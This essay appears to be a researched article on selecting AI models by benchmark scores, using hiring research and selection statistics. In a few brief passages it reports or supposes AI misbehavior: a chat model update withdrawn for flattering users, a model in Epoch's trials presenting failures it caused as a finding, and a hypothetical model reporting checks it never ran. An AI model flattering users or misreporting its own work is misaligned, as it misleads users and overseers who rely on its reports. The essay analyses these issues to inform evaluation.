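# Selecting AI models on top benchmark scores and the traits that selection hides

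## How AI models are chosen by score, and why hiring research applies

AI companies produce many versions of each model and release few of them. Users then choose from several hundred released models. Both choices rely heavily on test scores, which are easy to obtain and compare. A model should also tell the truth, keep working well when conditions change, refuse to help with serious harm and work well with people, but these qualities often don't count toward its score. Psychologists who study hiring have dealt with a similar problem for about a century. An employer who hires the applicants with the best test results also gets their honesty, temper and habits, good or bad.

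### Scores and the statistics behind them

The usual test for an AI model is a benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics that represents a task or ability and gives researchers a common way to compare models. The dataset pairs inputs with the desired outputs, and the metric turns a model's answers into a number. For example, GSM8K's test set has 1,319 school-level mathematics problems, and its metric is the percentage of correct final answers. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by numbers of this kind, such as a ranking of chatbots by user votes.

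Training changes a model's internal numerical values in many small steps, and developers periodically save a copy, called a checkpoint. A run of 250 steps with a save every 25 steps produces ten checkpoints. The candidate pool is the full set of checkpoints, training runs, models or job applicants from which someone chooses.

Two statistics describe such a pool. The standard deviation gives the typical distance of the candidates from their average. For $n$ candidates with scores $x_i$ and average $\bar{x}$, it is

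$$s_x = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

Four checkpoints that score 68, 68, 72 and 72 average 70, with a standard deviation of 2. Correlation describes how closely two properties $x$ and $y$ go together across the pool:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s_x}\cdot\frac{y_i-\bar{y}}{s_y}.$$

A correlation runs from −1 to +1. If the same four checkpoints answer honestly 80, 90, 80 and 90% of the time, the correlation between score and honesty is 0, and the score can't be used to tell which are more honest. If the figures are 90, 90, 80 and 80%, the correlation is −1, and anyone who picks a high scorer gets a less honest model.

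### Where people choose by score

The earliest choice happens within a single training run, when an engineer or a script keeps one checkpoint and discards the rest. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) studied this choice in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of a task. Each run produced 10, 11 or 31 candidate checkpoints. In *TiME* (2025), which describes small language models for single languages, each run produced 20, and the developers kept the one that most closely copied a larger "teacher" model on a separate set of texts. Developers also repeat whole runs with different settings and compare the results in the same way. They typically make both choices by a single number, without considering the model's honesty or its behavior toward a user in distress.

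Across 75 runs, Chang and colleagues found a median gap of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy between a run's best and worst checkpoints, but the gap was hard to exploit. In 60 runs on mathematics, they chose checkpoints by accuracy on about 300 validation questions, which developers keep out of training and use for choosing. On fresh questions, the chosen checkpoints beat the last one of each run by 0.01 points on average, with an uncertainty of about a third of a point either way. Choosing by likelihood, the probability that a checkpoint assigns to the reference answers, gave accuracy 0.70 points lower than keeping the last checkpoint (95% interval: 0.09 to 1.37 points lower). In this limited case, choosing on one score lowered a quality that the choice ignored, though the models were small and the quality was ordinary accuracy rather than anything to do with safety.

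Later, the developer decides which finished version, or release candidate, to launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated ChatGPT at the time. Its staff tested many small changes to training separately, combined them into one model and then reviewed that model for launch. OpenAI was therefore choosing among possible changes as much as among whole models, and it did not say how many of either it considered. The review included benchmarks in mathematics, coding and chat, which the company treated as a proxy for usefulness. Expert staff also tried the model by hand, safety teams tested it, and a small share of users received it in a trial that tracked their ratings and preferences.

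Only some of these checks could stop a launch. The safety tests that could do so dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and for hallucination, or stating falsehoods as fact, served more to track progress. OpenAI published the account after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model for flattering users, and it committed to treating such behavior as grounds for blocking a launch. Developers now report a good deal about these traits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, issued with the model, covers honesty and includes a long assessment of alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend. But a developer can test a trait without using the result to choose a model. For the purposes of selection, a trait is unmeasured if it plays no part in the choice, even if someone has tested it.

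Buyers have the largest pool to choose from. Arena (2026), a site that ranks models by votes from people who compare their answers, listed 427 models on November 22, 2026, based on 9.2 million votes. Its main text table ranks them at "everyday chat". Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first, 7 points ahead of the next model. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale from chess, Carbon would win about 51 of 100 comparisons with that model.

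Other rankings combine fixed tests. VentureBeat describes those of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis as closely watched by developers and enterprise buyers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its main index is a weighted average of nine tests, in which the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A model that cuts its hallucination rate from 40% to 20% therefore gains only 1 point on the index (0.05 × 20), while a model that improves by ten points on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test with a weight of 15%, gains 1.5.

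It is less clear how closely buyers follow such tables. For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers and found that seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. Participants distrusted the rankings and used them as a rough way to narrow the field before trying models themselves. Eight academics do not represent corporate buyers. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), which examines the choice of medical models, likewise accepts leaderboards as a quick way to compare many models but not as the only method. Even when leaderboards are used only to make a shortlist, a model that ranks too low is excluded before a trial that might have shown its other strengths.

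The people Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed found several things missing from the tables, including hallucination and failure rates, resistance to attack, and style. Arena has begun to fill some of these gaps. In July 2026 it added a ranking that combines user preference with factual accuracy, which has a default weight of 25%. At launch, visitors had to turn this ranking on in a filter menu (Arena, *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, 2026). In October Arena (2026) introduced an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions of real work as agents. These additions matter more as the scores converge. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between top models is shrinking and that competition is moving toward cost, reliability and usefulness.

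### The same decision about people

Hiring is one of the oldest subjects in industrial-organizational psychology, the study of people at work. In this field, the predictor is the test an employer uses to select applicants, and the criterion is the later performance the employer wants to forecast. Suppose an insurance company gives 200 applicants a reasoning test, hires the ten with the highest scores, and collects supervisors' ratings a year later. The test is the predictor and the ratings are the criterion. Honesty is an unmeasured trait if the company never assessed it.

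A developer choosing among 20 checkpoints is in much the same position as an employer. There are more candidates than places, the test is imperfect, and the job involves more than the test measures. OpenAI has called its benchmarks a proxy for usefulness. In the terms of hiring research, the benchmarks are the predictor and usefulness is the criterion. The basic mathematics also applies, because it concerns the spread of scores, the correlation between traits and the share of candidates selected, whether or not the candidates are people.

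The numbers from hiring research don't carry over to AI models. A correlation between reasoning ability and conscientiousness among job applicants is no evidence of how accuracy and honesty are related among checkpoints. Unlike applicants, checkpoints from one run also share most of their history, so they may differ much less from one another. If they do vary little, selecting among them will have little effect.

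Models also differ from applicants in how they can be tested before the choice and used or changed after it. An applicant fills one job, whereas a company can run copies of one model for millions of users at once. Every copy then has any flaw that came with the high score, and there is no colleague of a different character to catch it. However, developers can retest a model as often as they can afford. Artificial Analysis runs some of its tests three or five times per model, and unlike a person, the model does not remember the questions from one attempt to the next. Repeating a test averages out the luck of a single attempt, but not the luck of which questions the test contains. A developer who discovers a flaw can also retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

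The hiring analogy is weakest where developers build a model with the test in view. Applicants can practice for an employer's test, but a developer creates the models it chooses among, sometimes training them on the same measure it later uses to choose. *PragReST* (2026), a project to teach models to understand what speakers imply without saying it, kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a fresh set of questions, scored by the same method that had supplied the reward during training. Public rankings face a similar problem. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in September, it gave more weight to private test sets "to prevent gaming".

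The classic statistics of hiring describe a choice among existing candidates, but do not cover how training toward the test changes the whole pool beforehand. Training could lower a hidden trait in every candidate, and the final choice could then have no effect on that trait.

### What "worse" means

Suppose a developer has $n$ candidates, each with a score $S_i$ and an unmeasured trait $H_i$, and picks the one with the highest score. Whether that choice makes $H$ worse depends on the comparison, as an example with five hypothetical checkpoints shows.

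| Checkpoint | Accuracy (%) | Honest answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 84 |
| B | 72 | 90 |
| C | 74 | 81 |
| D | 75 | 79 |
| E | 78 | 86 |

The developer picks E for its accuracy. On honesty, E scores 2 points above the pool average of 84 but 4 points below B, the most honest candidate. If the previous model gave honest answers 88% of the time, E is also 2 points worse than its predecessor. Whether the choice improved or degraded honesty therefore depends on which of these E is compared with.

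The pool's average is the right baseline for isolating the effect of choosing by score, because picking at random would match it in the long run. If top scorers regularly fall below that average on honesty, choosing by score does harm that picking at random would not.

The chosen model looks much worse when compared with the best candidate available. It can at best tie, and it usually falls short even when score and trait are unrelated. If the honesty of 20 candidates follows a bell curve unrelated to their scores, the top scorer's expected honesty is average, while the most honest of the 20 is expected to be about 1.87 standard deviations higher. In machine learning, this shortfall is called regret. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), on reducing the feedback needed to compare language models, uses regret to judge checkpoint choices. In 71 of 72 cases, the selection rule picked the checkpoint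 that also ranked first on a much larger set of answers, and in the remaining case the estimated regret was 0.151. However, that regret concerns the same quality that the rule scored. Regret on an unmeasured trait can be large even when the rule works perfectly. It is also a real loss only if the developer could have accepted the alternative. B, for example, is more honest than E but six points less accurate.

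Users are most likely to notice a change from the previous model, and developers report such changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates that model's alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Such a comparison alone cannot show that choosing by score caused the difference, because Sonnet 5 is also more capable than the earlier Sonnets, and a new model may differ from the old one in data, training methods and size.

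## What hiring tests and benchmarks predict, and what they miss

Psychologists call the correlation between a test's scores and later performance its criterion validity. It averages about 0.4 for the best single hiring methods and about 0.3 or less for tests of reasoning ability, so the scores leave most of the variation in job performance unexplained. Researchers have only begun to collect this kind of evidence for AI models.

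### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth to an employer

Take the insurance company that hires ten of 200 applicants on a reasoning test. Suppose the job is settling claims, and that the applicants, if the company hired them all, would settle 100 claims a week on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, an applicant whose score lies $z$ standard deviations above the average has an expected performance of

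$$\bar{y} + r\,z\,s_y,$$

where $\bar{y}$ and $s_y$ are the average and standard deviation of performance. The ten highest of 200 scores lie about two standard deviations above the average. With a validity of 0.3, the company can expect 100 + 0.3 × 2 × 20 = 112 claims a week from each hire. Together the ten settle about 120 more claims a week than ten people picked at random, which is a good return on a short test.

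The forecast for any one person is much weaker. People with the same score still differ in performance, with a standard deviation of

$$s_y\sqrt{1-r^2} = 20\sqrt{0.91} \approx 19,$$

which is almost as wide as the 20 in the whole pool. About a quarter of the hires will settle fewer than 100 claims and so do worse than the average applicant. If the company compares two applicants picked at random, the one with the higher score will turn out to be the better clerk about 60% of the time ($\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$), against 50% for a coin toss. The company gains because it hires ten people and their differences average out. A developer that releases a single checkpoint gets one draw from that wide spread.

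### Current estimates for common tests

According to SIOP, the field's professional society, psychologists considered cognitive ability (general reasoning and learning ability) the best predictor of work performance for more than half a century. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated its correlation with job performance at 0.51. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31, largely because they judged that earlier researchers had overcorrected for the narrow range of scores among people already hired. The best predictor in the 2022 analysis, at 0.42, was the structured interview, in which every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers rate the answers on a set scale.

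Sackett (2021), the online edition of the full analysis, lists the new averages beside those from 1998. The last column gives the level a test exceeds in about nine of ten settings.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Exceeded in nine settings of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Life-history questionnaire, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
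| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

All these figures are higher than the correlations researchers observe. Supervisors' ratings, the usual criterion, contain a good deal of chance and personal taste, which lowers the observed correlation. To correct for this, analysts divide the observed correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability, the share of its variation that reflects real differences. For cognitive ability, the average observed correlation was 0.24 and the reliability was 0.60, so the corrected correlation is $0.24/\sqrt{0.60} = 0.31$.

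A test's average validity can also differ from its validity for a particular employer. The middle 80% of validities for structured interviews run from 0.18 to 0.66. An employer using the interview would pick the better of two applicants about 56% of the time at the bottom of that range and about 73% at the top. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might prefer the life-history questionnaire, which has a lower average validity but a higher one at the bottom of its range.

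Most of the methods at the top of the list sample the job itself, or the knowledge and experience it needs, while tests of ability and personality measure general traits that someone believes the job requires. AI benchmarks divide in a similar way. A benchmark that has models fix faults in real software samples a programmer's work, while competition mathematics indicates some more general ability. By analogy, someone choosing a model for programming should trust the software benchmark more, though the figures for people don't establish that it predicts better for models.

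A newer estimate of how well cognitive ability predicts job performance is even lower. Sackett and colleagues report a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of results) that covered 113 studies from this century and found a validity of only 0.23. One explanation proposed in the meta-analysis is that work has changed. Manufacturing jobs dominated the older data, and employers there cared mostly about how much workers produced and how well. Team-based jobs require more cooperation, and employers now count it when they judge performance. If that explanation is right, ability tests still predict roughly what they always did, but employers now also judge workers on things the tests never predicted well.

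### Doing the task, helping others and doing harm

Psychologists divide job performance into parts. Task performance is the work in the job description, such as settling claims correctly. Citizenship behavior is helpful behavior that the job doesn't strictly require, such as giving time to a struggling colleague or treating people with courtesy. Counterproductive behavior is voluntary conduct that harms the organization or its members, including theft, shirking and spreading rumors, and even a clerk who excels at the assigned tasks can engage in it.

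Gonzalez-Mulé, Mount and Oh (2014), in *A meta-analysis of the relationship between general mental ability and nontask performance*, pooled the evidence on how ability relates to citizenship and counterproductive behavior at work. After correction for measurement error, ability correlated 0.23 with citizenship across 43 samples and −0.02 with counterproductive behavior across 35. Ability mattered more than personality for task performance, about as much for citizenship, and far less for counterproductive behavior. Fradera (2014), in *There's a problem with assuming the most intelligent candidates make the best employees*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, describes ability's link to citizenship as far weaker than its link to task performance.

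The insurance company's ten hires score two standard deviations above the pool, so these correlations imply that their citizenship is about 0.46 standard deviations above the average applicant's and their harmful conduct about 0.04 below. The second difference is practically zero. If one applicant in twenty would steal from the company, about one hire in twenty would too, just as if the company had picked at random, and the chance that at least one of the ten would steal is about 40%.

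Sackett and colleagues think the comparison of how strongly ability correlates with different parts of performance needs revisiting, since it may contain the same overcorrection as the older validity figures. Removing the overcorrection could lower the 0.23 for citizenship but would hardly change the −0.02, because these corrections enlarge a correlation roughly in proportion to its size.

A more serious complication is that the results depend on who reports the harm. When Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues excluded employees' reports about themselves, more able employees appeared to behave better. Fradera takes this as a sign that intelligent people misbehave as much as anyone but get caught less. Alternatively, supervisors who admire someone's work may give that person the benefit of the doubt on conduct. Under either explanation, the ratings of harm partly reflect ability. Someone who judges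 an AI model's honesty from its polished final answers may also be partly measuring its ability.

An average near zero can also hide a relationship that exists only for some people. Harris-Watson, Miller and Carter (2024), in *Revisiting the Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on Counterproductive Work Behavior*, found in two large samples that higher ability went with less harmful conduct among employees low in "stability", a blend of conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional steadiness. They found no such relationship among highly stable employees. They suggest that foresight restrains only people who feel some temptation. This would also explain why, in older research, criminologists found less delinquency among more able adolescents while workplace studies found little or no relationship, since employers have already screened out many unstable people, directly or through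 their work histories.

So the effect of choosing on ability may depend on whether applicants have already been screened for character. It might reduce harmful conduct somewhat in an unscreened group, but would not change it in a screened one. Nothing in these studies suggests that hiring the most able applicants makes conduct worse, but an employer would be mistaken to rely on an ability test to screen for character.

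### Best effort and ordinary days

Even within task performance, psychologists distinguish what people can do (maximum performance) from what they usually do (typical performance). Sackett and colleagues give the example of the US Army's Project A in the 1980s, which measured maximum performance. Soldiers carried out set tasks, such as repairing a broken radio, while a trained observer used a checklist to record whether they did each step correctly. Most people try hard for the short time that someone is watching, but their performance over months of ordinary work depends on effort and habit as well as skill.

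In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli compared the typical and maximum performance of supermarket cashiers. Electronic registers recorded each cashier's speed and accuracy during ordinary shifts. The cashiers also rang up standard carts of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could, knowing they were being timed. Speed on the timed test correlated only weakly with speed on ordinary shifts, so a manager who promoted the fastest cashiers on the test would have missed many of the fastest on ordinary shifts. Across later research on many jobs, typical and maximum performance correlate at about 0.42, and ability is more closely related to maximum performance.

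The cashier researchers say a measure captures maximum performance when people know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best and have to keep it up only briefly. A benchmark comes close to this. Models don't get bored or save their strength, so the equivalent of effort is a clearly worded question, a checkable answer, suitable tools and plenty of computation. The benchmark score measures what the model can do under these favorable conditions, whereas customers supply vaguer requests and messier files, and may run the model on cheaper settings.

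Honesty and care are, almost by definition, matters of typical behavior. A manager who wants to know whether a clerk is honest needs to know what the clerk does when nobody is checking. The equivalent for a model is how often, over many thousands of ordinary sessions, it reports running a check that it never ran. If it does so once in 500 sessions, a test of 200 sessions would miss the fault completely about two times in three ($0.998^{200} \approx 0.67$). At a million sessions a day, the same fault would produce about 2,000 false reports daily.

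Developers can rerun a model as often as they like, so they can grade a random sample of realistic sessions. OpenAI tried new ChatGPT versions with a small share of users, which came closer to typical use than a benchmark does. However, the trial tracked what users liked, and users may like a wrong answer.

Sackett and colleagues note that choosing on maximum performance can still make sense for an organization whose training, leadership and culture bring everyday work close to people's best. A company that gives its model precise instructions, good tools and a reviewer for every output is in a similar position. A company that gives its model broad access and checks little of what it does should care more about typical performance.

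### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

Criterion validity concerns what a score predicts, while construct validity concerns whether the test measures the quality it is supposed to. A mathematics benchmark lacks construct validity if models can pass it by recalling answers from their training data, or if it rewards a particular answer format more than mathematical skill.

In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues published *Measuring What Matters*, the largest review of this problem. A team of 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found recurring weaknesses in how their makers defined what they were measuring, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with a statistical test for comparing models. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a model that scores 72% is better than one that scores 70%. On 300 questions,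 chance could easily produce a gap that small. The team was especially concerned with abstract qualities such as safety and robustness, which are hard to define and which benchmark makers have to turn into specific questions with specific right answers.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists more ways scores go wrong. Models may have seen the test questions during training, and human annotators sometimes mark the wrong answer as correct. Trivial changes, such as a paraphrase or a different name in an arithmetic problem, can shift a model's score drastically. Kearns proposes estimating an ability from many imperfect tests, as psychologists do with personality, rather than equating it with any one benchmark. The method also accounts for model size, which strongly affects scores on nearly all the tests. On results from a public leaderboard,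 it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than an existing approach that ignored measurement error.

That is useful evidence that the estimated abilities are more than quirks of particular tests. However, Kearns's analysis uses another benchmark as its criterion, much as an employer might show that one reasoning test predicts results on another without looking at anyone's work.

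### Checking benchmark scores against real work

The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In autumn 2026 it also ran a test closer to what an employer would do, giving leading models some of its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, published in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and the design of new studies. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

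Epoch's staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper counts a score of 65% as a failed task, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back, and the unmet requirements tended to include the harder parts. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under study. A benchmark of well-defined coding problems would probably not reveal such carelessness, because it doesn't require the model to judge whether its own experiment makes sense.

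The second round, in November, again covered six models, this time newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but on the hand-graded work Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by humans.

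Here the index is the predictor and the graded work is the criterion. It is tempting to conclude from the 17 points that the index predicts little, but one pair of models can't establish that. Even a very good test leaves differences among candidates with equal scores. If scores and work follow bell curves, the gap in performance between two tied candidates has a standard deviation of

$$s_y\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}.$$

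Suppose the quality of work varies across models with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the index had a validity of 0.9, far above that of any hiring test, this formula would give about 12 points, and a gap of 17 or more would still occur in about one tied pair out of six. At a validity of 0.3, it would occur in about half. The result is therefore consistent with both a strong and a weak index. Using all six models would not settle the matter either, because with so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A buyer can safely conclude from the study that a tie on the index does not guarantee equally good work.

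The size of the gap is uncertain too. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over the October round's 11 tasks would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Allowing only one attempt per task adds more random variation. The work also comes from a single employer that studies AI, and its own staff set the standard. Epoch had dropped a simple charting task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the remaining tasks were harder than the staff's actual mix of work.

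Models rank differently on other samples of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields that include law, finance and chip design, but found it poor at software engineering. GDPx covers fields where its makers expect the most advanced models to be most valuable, while Epoch chose work its own staff regularly do. The two rankings may both be right, just as an employer hiring an accountant and one hiring a designer would rank the same applicants differently.

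The Remote Labor Index uses a stricter criterion, whether a paying client would accept the work. Human judges compare a model's work on real freelance projects, in fields from architecture to video, with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent at the benchmark's launch had reached 2.5%.

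These studies clearly improve on predicting one benchmark from another, but they mostly grade the finished product, which corresponds to task performance. A client who accepts an architectural drawing learns little about whether the model would have admitted to guessing a measurement, or what it would have done with confidential files it came across while working. The correlation between ability and that sort of conduct is close to zero in people. Conduct has to be measured separately in models, and buyers who choose by quality of work alone don't have that information.

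## What picking the top score does to luck, skill and unmeasured traits

Ability and harmful conduct are almost uncorrelated among employees, so hiring for ability has little effect on harmful conduct. A short formula extends this to any score, unmeasured trait and candidate pool by giving the average effect of picking the top scorer. Applying it to AI models requires allowing for luck in the scores and for pools where the relationship between score and trait isn't linear.

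### A formula for the shift

The formula that forecast a clerk's performance from a test score also works for an unmeasured trait $H$, provided that the average level of the trait rises or falls in a straight line with the score. The top scorer's selection intensity, $i$, is the distance of its score above the pool average in standard deviations. If $\bar{H}$ is the pool's average on the trait, $s_H$ the trait's standard deviation and $r$ its correlation with the score, the expected shift in the trait is

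$$E[H_{\text{chosen}}]-\bar{H}=i\,r\,s_H.$$

A top score is above average, so $i$ is positive, and so is any standard deviation. Choosing on a score therefore lowers an unmeasured trait, on average, only if $r$, the correlation between the two in the pool, is negative. It might be negative if the scoring rewards confident guesses. If $r$ is zero, even strong selection has no average effect on the trait.

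The formula can be far off for a single choice, as the five hypothetical checkpoints described earlier, A to E, show. Their accuracy and honesty had a correlation of −0.17. Checkpoint E had the highest accuracy, 1.55 standard deviations above the average, and honesty had a standard deviation of 3.85 points. The formula therefore gives 1.55 × (−0.17) × 3.85 = −1.0 points, which would make E 1 point less honest than average. E was in fact 2 points more honest than average.

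If scores follow a bell curve, the expected intensity depends only on the size of the pool:

| Candidates | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected intensity of the top scorer | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Testing 1,000 candidates instead of 20 takes 50 times as much testing but raises the intensity $i$, and with it any shift in a hidden trait, by a factor of only 1.7. That figure assumes the scores are independent draws from a bell curve. Checkpoints from one run don't meet that assumption, so a developer with real scores should calculate $i$ from them directly.

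### One choice among 20 checkpoints

Suppose 20 checkpoints have an average accuracy of 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and answer honestly 85% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The top scorer's expected accuracy is 73.7%. Its expected honesty depends on how accuracy and honesty are correlated across checkpoints. With a correlation of +0.3, its honesty is expected to be 0.56 standard deviations above average, or about 87.2%. With no correlation it stays at 85%, and with a correlation of −0.3 it falls by the same 0.56 standard deviations, to about 82.8%. All three figures are below the previous model's 88%, while the most honest of the 20 checkpoints would be at about 92.5%.

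| Correlation in the pool | Expected honesty of the top scorer | Against the pool average | Against the most honest checkpoint | Against the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 87.2% | +2.2 | −5.2 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 85.0% | 0 | −7.5 | −3.0 |
| −0.3 | 82.8% | −2.2 | −9.7 | −5.2 |

Every entry in the last two columns is negative, even where high scorers tend to be more honest. In the middle row, the whole pool was already less honest than the old model, and the choice of checkpoint had no effect on honesty. A developer who sees honesty fall by 3 points from one model to the next might wrongly blame that choice.

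As with the clerks' performance, the top scorer's honesty is nearly as uncertain as a random draw's. With a correlation of 0.3 in either direction, the standard deviation of its honesty is 3.9 points, compared with 4 for a random draw. If the correlation is −0.3, the top scorer has about a 28% chance of being more honest than the pool average, and if it is +0.3, the same chance of being less honest. Developers will also find it hard to tell which row of the table applies. Across 20 independent checkpoints, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Neighboring checkpoints in a run resemble each other, which raises that threshold. A developer with a single run would usually fail to detect a correlation of −0.3.

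### Skill and luck in the winning score

So far the score has counted as exact. In practice it is the sum of skill, meaning the accuracy a checkpoint would show on an unlimited supply of similar questions, and an error that depends on which questions came up and how the model happened to answer them. If skill and error are unrelated, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up, and the reliability of the score is

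$$R=\frac{s_T^2}{s_T^2+s_E^2},$$

where $s_T$ and $s_E$ are the standard deviations of skill and error.

The top scorer probably has both more skill and better luck than the rest. If both follow bell curves, a fraction $R$ of its lead over the pool average is skill on average, and the rest disappears on new questions. The real gain in skill is $i\sqrt{R}\,s_T$. If luck has nothing to do with the unmeasured trait, the trait shifts by

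$$i\,\sqrt{R}\;r_T\,s_H,$$

where $r_T$ is its correlation with skill. Noise in the test shrinks both effects by the same factor. For the 20 checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 2 points in skill and a correlation of −0.3 between skill and honesty, the averages come out as follows:

| Reliability | Apparent lead in accuracy | Real lead | Luck | Shift in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.73 | 3.73 | 0 | −2.24 |
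| 0.5 | 5.28 | 2.64 | 2.64 | −1.58 |
| 0.2 | 8.35 | 1.67 | 6.68 | −1.00 |

With a noisier test the winner looks better and is worse. It also costs less honesty, since a checkpoint that won by luck is otherwise much like the others. In all three rows the developer gives up 0.6 points of honesty for each point of real accuracy. (A developer who estimates the correlation from measured scores should use the first formula, without $\sqrt{R}$, because the noise has already weakened that correlation.)

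The luck column shows the winner's curse, named for auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an oil field tends to win it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed more generally that the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, even if each estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, because it won, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the truly best option's estimate does. Since that excess averages zero for the truly best option, it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

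The optimizer's curse is worst when the options are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. The expected disappointment is then 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten, as in the table of intensities. Real differences between the options reduce it, but by less than the original article suggested. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported a mistake in their simulation. For three options with true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. With true values two standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.21 rather than 0.05.

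Their remedy is to pull every estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand, with noisier estimates pulled further, and only then choose. In the simplest case, this means multiplying each candidate's lead over the average by the test's reliability, $R$. If a checkpoint scores 75.3% in a pool averaging 70%, and the test has a reliability of 0.5, its expected accuracy is about 72.6%. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. That is a fair objection for a one-off business decision, but a developer can estimate $R$ by testing its checkpoints repeatedly on different questions and measuring how well the results agree.

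If every candidate's score is equally reliable, the adjustment changes only what the developer should expect from the winner, not which model wins. It can change which model wins when reliability differs, for example if one model's rating is based on 1,000 votes and another's on 50,000.

### How much luck public leaders have had

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse on 14 public benchmarks. They drew random sets of tasks from each benchmark, re-ranked the models on each set and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the result to the benchmark's full length.

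On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 entries (each a model together with the software that runs it) tied for the lead at 79.2% in a snapshot from February 2026. Xu and colleagues estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points of that score. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. They also found a leading group of 13 entries whose order the benchmark couldn't determine. A buyer who chooses any of those 13 for another trait probably gives up little programming skill.

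The estimate is lower than the simple formula gives. A score near 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so if 13 equally skilled entries had unrelated errors, luck would add about 3 points to the best score. But the entries aren't equally skilled, and because they all attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same ones, much of their luck is shared and cancels out when they are compared.

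Luck adds more to the top score on short tests. The estimated luck reached 3.9 points on an instruction-following test with 50 tasks, and halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues checked their method by picking leaders on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The leaders' original scores were off by 2.4 points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.7. The method corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for variation between runs of the same model or any benefit from having seen the questions in training.

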